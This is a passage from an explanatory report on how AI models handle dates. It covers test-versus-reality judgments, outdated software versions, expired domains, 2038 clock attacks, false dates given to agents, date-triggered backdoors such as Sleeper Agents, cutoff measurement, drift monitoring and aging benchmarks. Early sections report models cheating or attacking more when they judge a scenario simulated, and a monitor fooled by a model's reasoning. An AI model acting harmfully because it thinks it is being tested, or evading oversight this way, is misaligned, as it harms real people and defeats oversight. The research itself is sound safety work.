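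A model's behaviour also varies with the kind of artificial setting it thinks it is in. In a related study, Google DeepMind examined Gemini's reasoning in three sets of invented scenarios that tempted it to cheat, falsify records or blackmail someone. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when it described the scenario in its reasoning as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation. The researchers had no direct evidence that the interpretation caused the behaviour. If it did, date disbelief could be risky, because the model that edited the newsletter had classed the text as fiction, which is closer to a simulation than to a safety test.

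### Evidence that could separate the two cases

A date after the training cutoff does not, on its own, help a model tell real use from a test, because such a date is likely in both. A model in real use will nearly always see a date later than its cutoff, and a tester who wants a realistic scenario will choose one too. Only a date before the cutoff is informative, because the model could not have existed then, so either the clock is wrong or the scenario is invented.

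A search helps if the person who might be lying doesn't control the results. This is why a search could settle Karpathy's argument after pasted evidence had failed. In a fully simulated environment, though, the tester also controls the search results.

Security certificates are harder to fake. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a recognised authority, and an imitation can't reproduce the signature without the authority's secret key. Certificates also have start and end dates, so a valid one gives some indication of the time. Anthropic's internal research model compared the authority's certificate with a published fingerprint and found an exact match, which was good evidence that the internet was real. But the model also treated a reply time of 0.155 seconds as too fast for a real connection, and concluded that it was in a replica.

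Even a certificate check is only as trustworthy as the tool that performs it. In AISI's simulated scenarios, the model that wrote the tool output could report that a certificate was valid without running a check. Claude Opus 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning and considered testing whether the certificate would pass a real calculation.

The strongest evidence is something the model can verify without a tool. Suppose nobody had factorised a certain large number by the model's training cutoff, and the user now supplies two factors. The model can check them by multiplying, and a forger could not have made them up. This would show that somebody had done new work since the cutoff, though it would not establish today's date.

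Good evidence can fail to change a model's mind once it has settled on an answer. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from its incident separately, without the preceding conversation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%. To judge how well the fresh copies distinguish real from simulated output, one would also need to know how often they call simulated output real.

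The fresh copies had the advantage of seeing the evidence without the earlier reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which did read the reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated.

Direct statements worked better than clues. When Anthropic replayed the incident with an added statement that a server was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 abandoned its original course in every run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

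A model that can't tell whether a situation is real or a test can still compare the harm each mistake would do. Summarising an invented document from 2026 as though it were genuine does the tester no harm, but if the model attacks a real person it has wrongly classed as simulated, that person gets hurt.

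## Old software versions, false clocks and date triggers

A model's outdated assumptions can also help attackers. Most programs rely on *libraries*, packages of code that other people write and update. When someone finds a security flaw in a library, it is usually listed in a public catalogue under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and the library's developers release a corrected version. If a model then recommends the old version because it appeared in its training data, any new program that uses that version will contain a publicly documented flaw.

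### Old versions in new code

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked for Python code with a version number beside each library. The models answered without looking up versions.

For each of the ten models, the median release date of the chosen versions was 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff. The table shows five of the models.

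| Model | Cutoff | Median release date of chosen versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | April 2024 (model's own answer) | July 2023 | 9 months |
| Qwen3 30B | December 2024 (model's own answer) | May 2023 | 19 months |
| Qwen3 235B | December 2024 (model's own answer) | March 2023 | 21 months |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | about April 2024 | 16 months |
| Qwen3.5 397B | January 2026 (model's own answer) | June 2023 | 31 months |

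The training cutoff alone does not explain which versions the models chose. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 chose versions of almost the same age, although their stated cutoffs are 21 months apart. The models also tended to agree on particular versions. For the library djangorestframework, 73% of the version numbers they gave were 3.14.0.

Wang and colleagues suggest that old versions are more common in the training text. Programmers often record a library's version number in a file when they start a project, and leave it unchanged. Suppose 1,000 new projects a month record whichever version is current. If one version was current for ten months, and the newest has been current for two months when the training data ends, the data can contain 10,000 files with the older number and only 2,000 with the newer one. A model that gives the most frequent number will give the older one. Old copies of a Wikipedia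 article can outnumber the new one in the same way. The explanation fits the results, but the team did not count version numbers in any model's training data.

The exact gaps are uncertain because six of the ten cutoffs, including those at both ends of the range, came from asking the model. A model's answers about dates depend heavily on its post-training examples. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, so a cutoff of April 2024 looks too early, and its true gap is probably longer than nine months. The 16-month gap for GPT-5.4 is more reliable because OpenAI publishes the model's cutoff.

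Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks involved at least one library version with a known flaw. Of these flaws, 72% to 91% were public before the model's cutoff, so a later cutoff might not have prevented the bad choices. The training text may well have included both the version number and a report of its flaw, but the model still used that version in its code.

Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws hardly helped. The share of affected tasks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. When the prompt instead listed a recommended version of each library, the share fell to between 10.9% and 27.6%. The models could use the right version number when the prompt supplied it, but could not reliably produce it from memory.

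The figures for affected tasks probably overstate the risk in ordinary programming. The team used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and a flaw in a library does not always make the program that uses it vulnerable. If a model gave no version, the team's software filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted any flaws in that release. The most frequent flawed version, with 400 cases, was Django 6.0.1, which came out in January 2026. Nine of the ten models had earlier stated cutoffs, so the software probably filled in the version in most of these cases.

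Some old versions fail to install, which a programmer notices at once. Python 3.12, for example, no longer includes a module that many older libraries need during installation. On another set of tasks, the versions DeepSeek V3.2 chose installed and passed an automatic compatibility check 91% of the time under Python 3.10, but only 34% under Python 3.12. A programmer can easily miss a flawed version that installs normally, and correcting it can take work. For 95% of the flawed versions in the study, every release with the same first number also had a known flaw, so the programmer would have to move to a different major version, which often means changing the code.

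### What coding agents choose in practice

Flawed choices are much less common in data from real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. When AI agents added or updated a library, they chose a version with a flaw that was already public 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A corrected version existed for 87% of the agents' flawed choices and 83% of the people's.

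These percentages count individual libraries, while those from Wang and colleagues count whole tasks, so they are not directly comparable. The agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of changes. Even so, the agents' changes introduced 924 flawed versions and removed 826, a net increase of 98, while the people's introduced 659 and removed 1,975, a net decrease of 1,316.

Coding agents can look up a library's current version, but they don't always do so. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 tasks, three times each, without mentioning any library. Claude Opus 5.5 specified an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it used the expected library, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. The researchers counted a version as outdated if it excluded the latest release, whether or not it had a known flaw.

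The results depended strongly on the available tools. For Python and JavaScript packages, neither agent specified an outdated version in any run, mainly because they used installation commands that fetch the latest release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project's code, has no such command, and both agents specified outdated versions in every run, such as version 4 of a component when the latest was 7.0.1. The high rates that Wang and colleagues found for Python therefore apply to models working from memory. An agent may have the same old version numbers in its weights, but a command that fetches the latest release keeps them out of the program.

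Looking up a version doesn't guarantee a good choice. DeepSeek twice consulted a search index that was out of date. In another run it found that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". An old version was sometimes a sensible choice, as when both agents picked an old version of the programming language Kotlin for a project that had to work with Java 7.

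The researchers then added YUL, a program that blocks outdated versions and gives the agent the latest version number. This corrected 93% of the outdated runs for Opus and 96% for DeepSeek. But in 11 runs DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a possible *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in text a model will read. In one of its runs, the reasoning included "v7 doesn't exist". As Gemini did with documents from 2025, DeepSeek took something newer than its training data to be a probable forgery.

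The software around each agent may explain why only DeepSeek objected. DeepSeek received the message as an error from a file-writing tool, with nothing to identify YUL as the sender. Opus's system prompt included an instruction to treat such messages as coming from the user, and Opus accepted them. DeepSeek often accepted the correction after checking it, and its distrust caused a lasting failure in only two runs.

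### Names that change hands

Facts about who controls a web address or account can also expire. Once the owner gives up a name, an attacker may be able to register it and receive requests meant for the original owner.

In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) looked for such names in the output of four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models about 439,000 prompts and checked the outside components in the answers. One answer from GPT-4o-mini referred to camanjs.com, a domain once associated with a JavaScript package that people still downloaded 433 times a week. The domain had expired and was for sale. A buyer could have supplied malicious code to any website that loaded a script from it.

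Other outdated components carried less immediate risk. Owners had marked between 2.6% and 4.7% of the packages as no longer maintained. These packages still install, but new flaws in them may never be fixed. Between 13% and 23% of the links to scripts, style sheets and similar resources pointed to missing files on working sites. The researchers class these links as outdated, although their check can't distinguish a removed file from one that the model made up.

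Renamed accounts are a less obvious security risk. When a developer renames an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, GitHub forwards requests from the old address to the new one. If someone else registers the old name and creates a project with the same title, the forwarding stops and users of the old address get the newcomer's code. Fewer than 1% of the GitHub Actions components in the models' answers had a forwarded address. All the old account names were still taken when the researchers checked, so nobody could have hijacked these components at that time.

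The same problem affects catalogues of tools for AI agents. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), Li and Gao examined catalogues for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. Four catalogues contained a total of 212 entries under deleted GitHub accounts and 304 under renamed ones whose old names anyone could register. These outdated records are in the catalogues, not in a model's weights, but anyone who installs a tool from such an entry could get an attacker's code.

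Control of a domain can also give an attacker control of software published under its name. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) gives the example of Maven Central, a large library collection for Java, where anyone who proves control of example.com can publish packages under com.example. If the domain expires, a new owner could release a malicious "update" to packages that programs have relied on for years. Always taking the latest version would then make things worse, because that version would be the attacker's.

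Attackers have exploited expired domains without AI. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a web analytics service that closed in 2014. Attackers later registered its domain and used it to steal credit card details, and a 2022 report found more than 40 affected shopping sites. The owners of those sites could have searched their code for the dead address and deleted it. Even if they all had, a model trained on the old code could write the address into a new site. The risk is plausible, but none of these studies documents an attack that began with a model's suggestion.

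### Bringing 2038 forward

Trey Darley and Pedro Umbelino, who run an awareness campaign called the Epochalypse Project, argue that an attacker who controls a device's source for the date can trigger the year 2038 bug now. In the abstract of their 2025 hack.lu talk, *2038 is gonna be epoch!*, they wrote that for a resourceful attacker "2038 can be any old day they like". The same argument applies to the 2036 limit of the Network Time Protocol.

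Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now* describes two ways an attacker can make a device cross its 2038 date limit while other clocks still show the correct date. The attacker can direct the device to a fake time server, or send a false GPS signal if the device sets its clock by satellite. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* adds that attackers can also alter the dates in files and in messages between machines.

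Umbelino therefore wants the industry to treat the fault as a security vulnerability. A bug due in 2038 is easy to postpone, but manufacturers and their customers already have a scoring system for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first.

The best-documented example is CVE-2025-55068, a flaw in ProGauge MagLink LX4 consoles, which monitor fuel and water tanks. According to *Dover Fueling Solutions ProGauge MagLink LX4 Devices* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the consoles can't handle Unix times beyond a certain point. An attacker who changes the system time can cause login errors and put the device out of service. CISA rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 on one version of its scale and 8.8 on another. The manufacturer has released corrected software.

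A second tank gauge, the TLS4B, has a similar flaw. The 2038 rollover can lock out administrators, corrupt the logs and disrupt leak detection, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55067* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability catalogue.

These cases show that an attacker doesn't have to wait for 2038, but they are weaker evidence for attacks using forged time signals. The ProGauge advisory describes someone changing the system time manually and does not mention false GPS signals or time servers. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. The same advisory covers a secret key built into the software. Anyone who obtained the key could take complete control of the console and would have little need to tamper with the clock. Forged time is a greater concern for a device that is otherwise well protected but accepts the time from any source.

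The number of vulnerable devices is also uncertain. SecurityWeek reports that Umbelino found hundreds of thousands of potentially affected devices on the internet and confirmed the fault in products such as cars, routers, printers and alarms. Umbelino believes that power plants, satellites and nuclear submarines could have it too, but this is not a test result. The Telstra outage, which was not caused by an attack, shows how far a single false date can spread through a network.

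### A false date in an agent's context

An AI agent can also receive a false date. The date in its system prompt usually comes from the clock of the computer that runs it, so a forged time signal could give the model a false date as an ordinary line of text. Zahran and colleagues showed that some false dates lower a Llama model's scores on multiple-choice questions. Predictions about how a false date would affect an agent's decisions are based on reasoning rather than evidence.

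An expiry check is the simplest target for a false date. Suppose an agent hires contractors and must confirm that each one is insured. A contractor's policy ended on 31 March 2027, and the true date is 10 April. If the system prompt gives the date as 10 March, the agent will compare the two dates correctly and accept the expired policy. The same error could make it accept an expired discount code or a withdrawn permission. If the prompt's date is too late, the agent might reject a valid policy.

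The agent could act at the wrong time on tasks with deadlines. If its assumed date is three weeks behind, it might leave a tax return until after the real deadline. If the date is three weeks ahead, it might wrongly treat a supplier's order as late and cancel it.

A false date could also change which law an agent applies. If the German tenant who objects by email wrote today to an agent with a 2024 date, the agent could wrongly insist on a signed letter. If the agent searched only for rules in force "today", the error would be harder to notice, because the agent would find a genuine text of the old law that supports its answer.

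Conventional programs can make all these mistakes too. The tank gauge fails when its clock passes a limit, but an agent has no such limit and could keep working with any plausible date.

A model can in principle rule out any date before its training cutoff, so an attacker who gives it a false date is less likely to be noticed if that date falls after the cutoff. A model prone to date disbelief could still treat that date as suspect.

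An attacker might be able to influence an agent without changing its clock, by putting a false "as of" date in an email or web page, even when the system prompt gives the right date. In Phan and Nguyen's tests on Vietnamese addresses, a date in the question often affected the answer more than one in the system prompt. Those tests used true dates and no attacker, so they only suggest that such an attack could work.

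### Behaviour that depends on the year

In the previous examples, an attacker gives a false date to a model that is working normally. A model can also learn during training to behave harmfully when given a true date. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a year.

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained experimental models to write sound code when the prompt gave one year and code with security weaknesses when it gave a later one. The safety training methods of the time did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The paper shows that a date trigger can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces one.

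In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues found that a trigger need not appear in the training examples. They further trained models on narrow sets of apparently harmless examples. In one case, the model then behaved harmfully when the prompt gave a particular year, although the examples contained neither that year nor the harmful behaviour. The model had combined the examples with general knowledge from its earlier training. Searching the examples for suspicious dates or harmful answers would therefore not have exposed the trigger.

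The same study found that narrow training can also shift a model's apparent period without any trigger. After training on a small amount of old-fashioned material about one subject, a model answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. A developer could therefore accidentally change a model's assumed date with examples that don't mention the date.

Testing a model in only one year can miss a date trigger, however many tests the developer runs. Suppose a fault appears at random in one answer out of 1,000. The chance that it never appears in 10,000 independent tests is

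0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose the fault appears only when the prompt gives the year as 2028. If all 10,000 prompts give the year as 2026, the chance of missing it is 100%, and another million such prompts won't help.

Testing can also miss date rollover bugs. A program with two-digit years could pass every test in 1990 and fail in 2000. But testers for the year 2000 problem knew which date to try, and they could read the code to find calculations with years. A model's weights contain no readable line such as "if the year is 2028", and a trigger could be any year, or a recent event that implies the year.

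Testers can look for a backdoor by changing the date in the prompt, but a difference between years does not prove that a model has one. Its answer to the German tenant should change between 2024 and 2025, because the law changed. Finding no difference does not rule out a backdoor either. If a tester in 2026 puts 2028 in the prompt and the model writes sound code, the model may have no trigger for that year, or it may not have treated 2028 as the current year.

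## Detecting expired assumptions and testing for drift

To interpret the result of changing the date in a prompt, a tester needs to know which facts the model has learned. The most direct way to find out is to ask about events with known dates and look for the date at which the correct answers stop. Neither an announced cutoff nor the verb-tense method of van Adrichem and colleagues shows which facts the model has learned.

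### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

The questions must be impossible to answer before the event. To build LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions, and people kept 1,713, roughly seven for each week of news. They kept a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because anyone could have answered it in advance.

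The prompt for each tested model included an instruction to write "I don't know" instead of guessing. Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 by comparing it with the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

With the scores in date order, the team used *changepoint detection* to find sudden drops. Their algorithm, PELT, divides the sequence into segments so as to minimise a total cost. For drops in the average, the cost can be

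(sum of squared differences between each score and its segment's average) + (penalty × number of boundaries)

Suppose the average scores for six weeks are 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. If all six weeks form one segment, the average is 0.85 and the squared differences from it add up to about 2.58. A boundary after the third week creates two segments with averages of 1.5 and 0.2, and the squared differences add up to only 0.04. With a penalty of 0.5 per boundary, the total is 0.54, so the algorithm places a boundary there. A second boundary would reduce the sum by at most 0.04 but add another 0.5, so the algorithm stops at one. The tester doesn't have to decide in advance how many drops to look for.

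A drop can also mean that the model has started refusing questions. xAI's Grok-4 refused 6.5% of questions before its drops and 77% after them. A model trained to refuse questions about 2025 would show this pattern even if its training text covered 2025. The team therefore counted refusals separately and calls its result the earliest probable cutoff.

The table compares the measured drops with two other dates for six of the 35 models.

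| Model | Cutoff announced by developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
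| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

Asking a model for its cutoff is the least reliable of these methods. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a date almost three years before the announced one. It also refused to answer only 32% of the questions about events after its measured drop, and most of the answers it did give were wrong.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops in its scores may have gone through separate phases of training. But at least 13 of the 35 models have a drop in February 2023, and they come from nine companies, which are unlikely to have all changed their training text in the same month. The models may share a collection of web text that contains less text from that point on, or the questions may become harder. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-4 kept scoring well throughout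 2023. A model's last drop is better evidence about its own training than an earlier drop that many models share.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) used a narrower test on newer models. For each month tested, Jia asked each model 20 times which way the market had moved. The measured cutoff is the last month for which the model recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers. Jia reported no cutoff for three small models because their answers about earlier months were no better than guesses.

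Seven of the other models had announced cutoffs, and for five of them the measured date was earlier than the announced one. The difference was six months for GPT-5.5 (June instead of December 2025) and seven to eight months for two Gemini 2.5 models. Other researchers already use such estimates. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models generate research ideas, uses Jia's date for a Qwen model because the model's developer doesn't publish a cutoff.

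An incorrect training cutoff can distort the results of tests that rely on it. Jia removed the dates from monthly economic figures and asked models to identify the month each set came from. One model gave the right year for 11 of 16 months that were supposedly after its training, but about half of those months fell before its measured cutoff. It gave the right year for only 3 of the 8 months after that cutoff.

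### What models report about their own knowledge

A model could also indicate which facts it can recall correctly. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions.

In one prompt, the model chose from several possible values. In another, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model didn't know and was guessing. A single choice therefore gave both the model's answer and whether it claimed to know it.

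To prevent easy guesses from counting as knowledge, the team left out every figure that a model could have got right by repeating the previous month's, since interest rates often barely move from month to month. It also gave rises, cuts and unchanged months equal weight, because the Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of the months. After these corrections, guessing scores about 27%.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed not to know |
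|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |

The first two columns are only roughly comparable, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts while the correct answers cover only the 1,340 left after the exclusions. Even so, GPT-5 gave the right answer far too often for facts where it had chosen "I do not know". For example, it chose "I do not know" for Intel's closing share price in January 2021, then gave the exact price, $55.51, as its guess.

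The format may make GPT-5 look worse than it is. Picking a price from a list of four is easier than coming up with it, and a person who could only pick it from the list might honestly say "I don't know".

To find where each model's knowledge ends, Qian and colleagues calculated the midpoint between its accuracy for 2015 to 2020 and the accuracy expected from guessing. For a model with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 27%, the midpoint is 51%. The boundary is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims to know both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its announced cutoff. Llama 3.3's knowledge ended in the second quarter of 2021, but its claims to know continued for another seven quarters.

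LLMLagBench, which uses news questions, put the same Llama model's knowledge cutoff at September 2023, more than two years later than the share-price test did. Both results can be right, because major news stories appear on many more web pages than a month-end share price does. Finding out how current a model is for a particular job therefore requires testing it on the kind of facts the job depends on.

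### Changing the date and nothing else

Once testers know roughly what a model has learned, they can change the stated date and see whether the answers change when they shouldn't. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) applies this method to economic forecasts, because a model that seems to predict a past interest rate may simply have memorized it.

Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia gave each model the same economic figures with a real date and with a fake one. They told it to use no other knowledge from after a specified cutoff date. Their two tests differ only in that cutoff. The table gives one example.

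| Part of the prompt | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Date to forecast | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |
| US interest rate, growth and inflation | 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.5% | 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.5% |
| Knowledge limit in test I | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2002 |
| Knowledge limit in test II | 15 May 2005 | 15 May 2005 |

In test I, a model that keeps to the limit has no information about the economy of 2005 or 2030 beyond the three figures, so its forecasts for the two dates should be alike. If they differ, the model is probably using what it learned about the years after 2002.

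In test II, the model may use everything it learned up to May 2005, including news reports and central bank statements from that spring. It has no such background for 2030. A difference can therefore come from forbidden knowledge of later events or from permitted knowledge of the period. The second cause also matters because the model will lack that background when it forecasts the real future, so its accuracy on past dates will overstate its accuracy on future ones.

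The researchers tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. No model passed either test. In test I, the differences were statistically significant for every model and every economic variable, even after a strict correction for 80 comparisons.

The largest differences were around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008 with the real date, the models usually treated them as the start of a recession and forecast low growth and low inflation. Given the same figures with the 2030 date, they put more weight on the risk of inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often contained only sensible economic arguments, and its use of knowledge about later events became visible only through comparison with the fake date. One Qwen3 answer for August 2008 showed such knowledge directly by mentioning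 the fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

A model might also react to the year 2030 itself, for instance because that year appears in a lot of science fiction. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the limit to August 2025 and varied the stated date up to 2035. Most forecasts changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates. However, some of Qwen3's forecasts depended on the month, so a fake date should change only the year. Passing the tests wouldn't prove that a model doesn't have the problem, because it could use the same forbidden knowledge under both dates.

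Jia found related effects in newer models. The models predicted market movements from monthly economic figures, given with the true date, no date, or a date 66 months off. Jia measured how much more often they made pessimistic predictions for crisis months than for calm ones. Adding the true date widened this gap in all six models from 2026, in four of five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. When the date was false, the newer models' pessimism tended to follow the stated date rather than the figures.

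The test's results were sensitive to technical settings. For one Qwen model, the date widened the gap by 19 percentage points. When Jia ran the same weights with higher numerical precision, the effect fell to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. A tester comparing results from different months therefore has to check that the model ran with the same settings each time.

Stating a past date can also change how often a model's answers include claims to know an outcome, with little effect on accuracy. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume that it was the end of the month before each fact, the share of answers that contained a claim to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy was 76% without the instruction and 75% with it.

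### Why telling a model to forget doesn't work

Testing a model on events after its cutoff means waiting for them to happen. It would be quicker to use older events and tell the model to ignore what it knows about them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this gives the same results.

The researchers gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 were resolved before the earliest of the nine models' cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. A model that could do this should forecast both groups equally well.

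The researchers measured errors with the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. It worked best for business questions, where it removed 91% of the advantage, and worst for politics, where it removed 33%, perhaps because so many people write about elections and wars. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications that it was supposed to ignore.

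Human forecasters found the two groups of questions almost equally difficult, with average scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the newer questions were not simply harder. The team also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both.

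Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to catch the problem. Almost 99% of the reasoning from models trained specifically to reason did not explicitly mention later events, but these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the others did.

More detailed instructions can help a model keep to an earlier date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever happened, after telling it to know nothing beyond a year set zero to nine years before each event. The right answer was always "no". The model answered correctly 72% of the time with a plain instruction, and 90% of the time when it first had to restate its limit and then recall relevant facts with their dates.

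Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" kept out more knowledge from after that date than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Both instructions worked better when placed before the question than after it. But even a 10% failure rate is too high for testing how a model handles events it has never seen, so such a test needs events from after the model's measured cutoff.

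### Monitoring a model in service

Tests before release can't cover changes that happen afterwards, so operators also monitor models in use. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which deals with models that process a continuous stream of cases, distinguishes a change in the inputs, written P(X), from a change in the right answer to a given input, written P(Y | X).

In April 2020, both the inputs to the bank's fraud model and the right answers changed, as retired customers' online grocery orders became more common and stopped being suspicious. For German tenants who wanted to object to a notice by email, only the right answer changed, since a tenant could have asked exactly the same question in December 2024 and January 2025.

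Inputs are easier to monitor because nobody needs to know the right answers. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which Eliseev and Seleznev also used to compare forecasts:

D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| over all x

Here F₁(x) is the share of cases in the first period with a value of at most x, and F₂(x) is the corresponding share for the second period. For example, a bank might compare the sizes of online orders in two months.

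| Order size | First month | Second month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £20 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Up to £50 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Up to £100 | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

D is 0.20 unless the difference is larger at some amount between these. With *n* orders in each month, a D above about 1.36 × √(2/n) is significant at the 5% level. For 100 orders the threshold is 0.19, so this change is just above it. For a million orders it is 0.002, so a large bank would get an alarm for a change that makes no practical difference. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

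The opposite error, missing a real change, is worse. A monitor that has no correct answers to compare with can detect only changes in the inputs, so it would have missed the new rule for German tenants. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), monitors tracked 22 inputs and produced occasional false alarms before anything had changed. When the model's precision (the share of the cases it flagged that were real) later fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, none of the monitors gave a reliable signal.

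An operator can avoid this by measuring accuracy directly, but the right answers, or *labels*, often arrive late. If a bank needs 60 days to confirm a fraud, its accuracy figure on 1 March covers payments only up to the end of December. In the same simulation, which assumed 300 cases a day, an alarm based on precision went off soon after the model began to get worse when labels were immediate. A one-week delay in labels delayed the alarm by about 2,000 cases, and a one-month delay by about 9,000. Labels for mental health outcomes realistically take months or years, and with delays that long the alarm never went off during the simulation.

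Some labels never arrive, a case that *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) treats as an infinite delay. A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can measure accuracy only on the people it accepted. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that such a selection biases the result. A tenants' adviser has a similar problem, since people who lose a case after bad advice may not come back to report it.

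A change in the inputs can also come from a fault. If a broken clock dates every payment to 2006, retraining the fraud model on those payments would teach it the error. The right response is to repair the clock and discard the bad records.

### Test sets that go out of date

A test set is a list of questions with stored answers, and those answers can expire too. SelfAware, a test set from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a point. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common this is with a *dataset drift score*:

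(time-sensitive questions whose stored answer differs from the current one) / (all time-sensitive questions)

One study scored five widely used test sets from 2017 to 2023, using current answers from an automated web search. By July 2025, the scores ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ. On 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o mini gave an up-to-date answer that was marked wrong because it didn't match the stored one.

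These figures are probably too high. People checked a sample of the search results and found that about 10% were wrong, and each such error can make a correct stored answer look outdated. The figure for BoolQ is especially hard to believe because its questions are yes-or-no, so random answers would have differed from the stored ones only about half the time.

Old test sets can also reward outdated answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the stored answers. When given the passages, it agreed with the stored answers more often, by 12 percentage points. A developer choosing a model by this score would tend to pick the one that follows old documents most closely.

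### Reviewers with an incomplete record

Many companies have a second model check an assistant's answers before a user sees them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether these second models detect when an answer relies on a document that a newer one has replaced. The test used 48 pairs of internet standards, whose publisher records every replacement.

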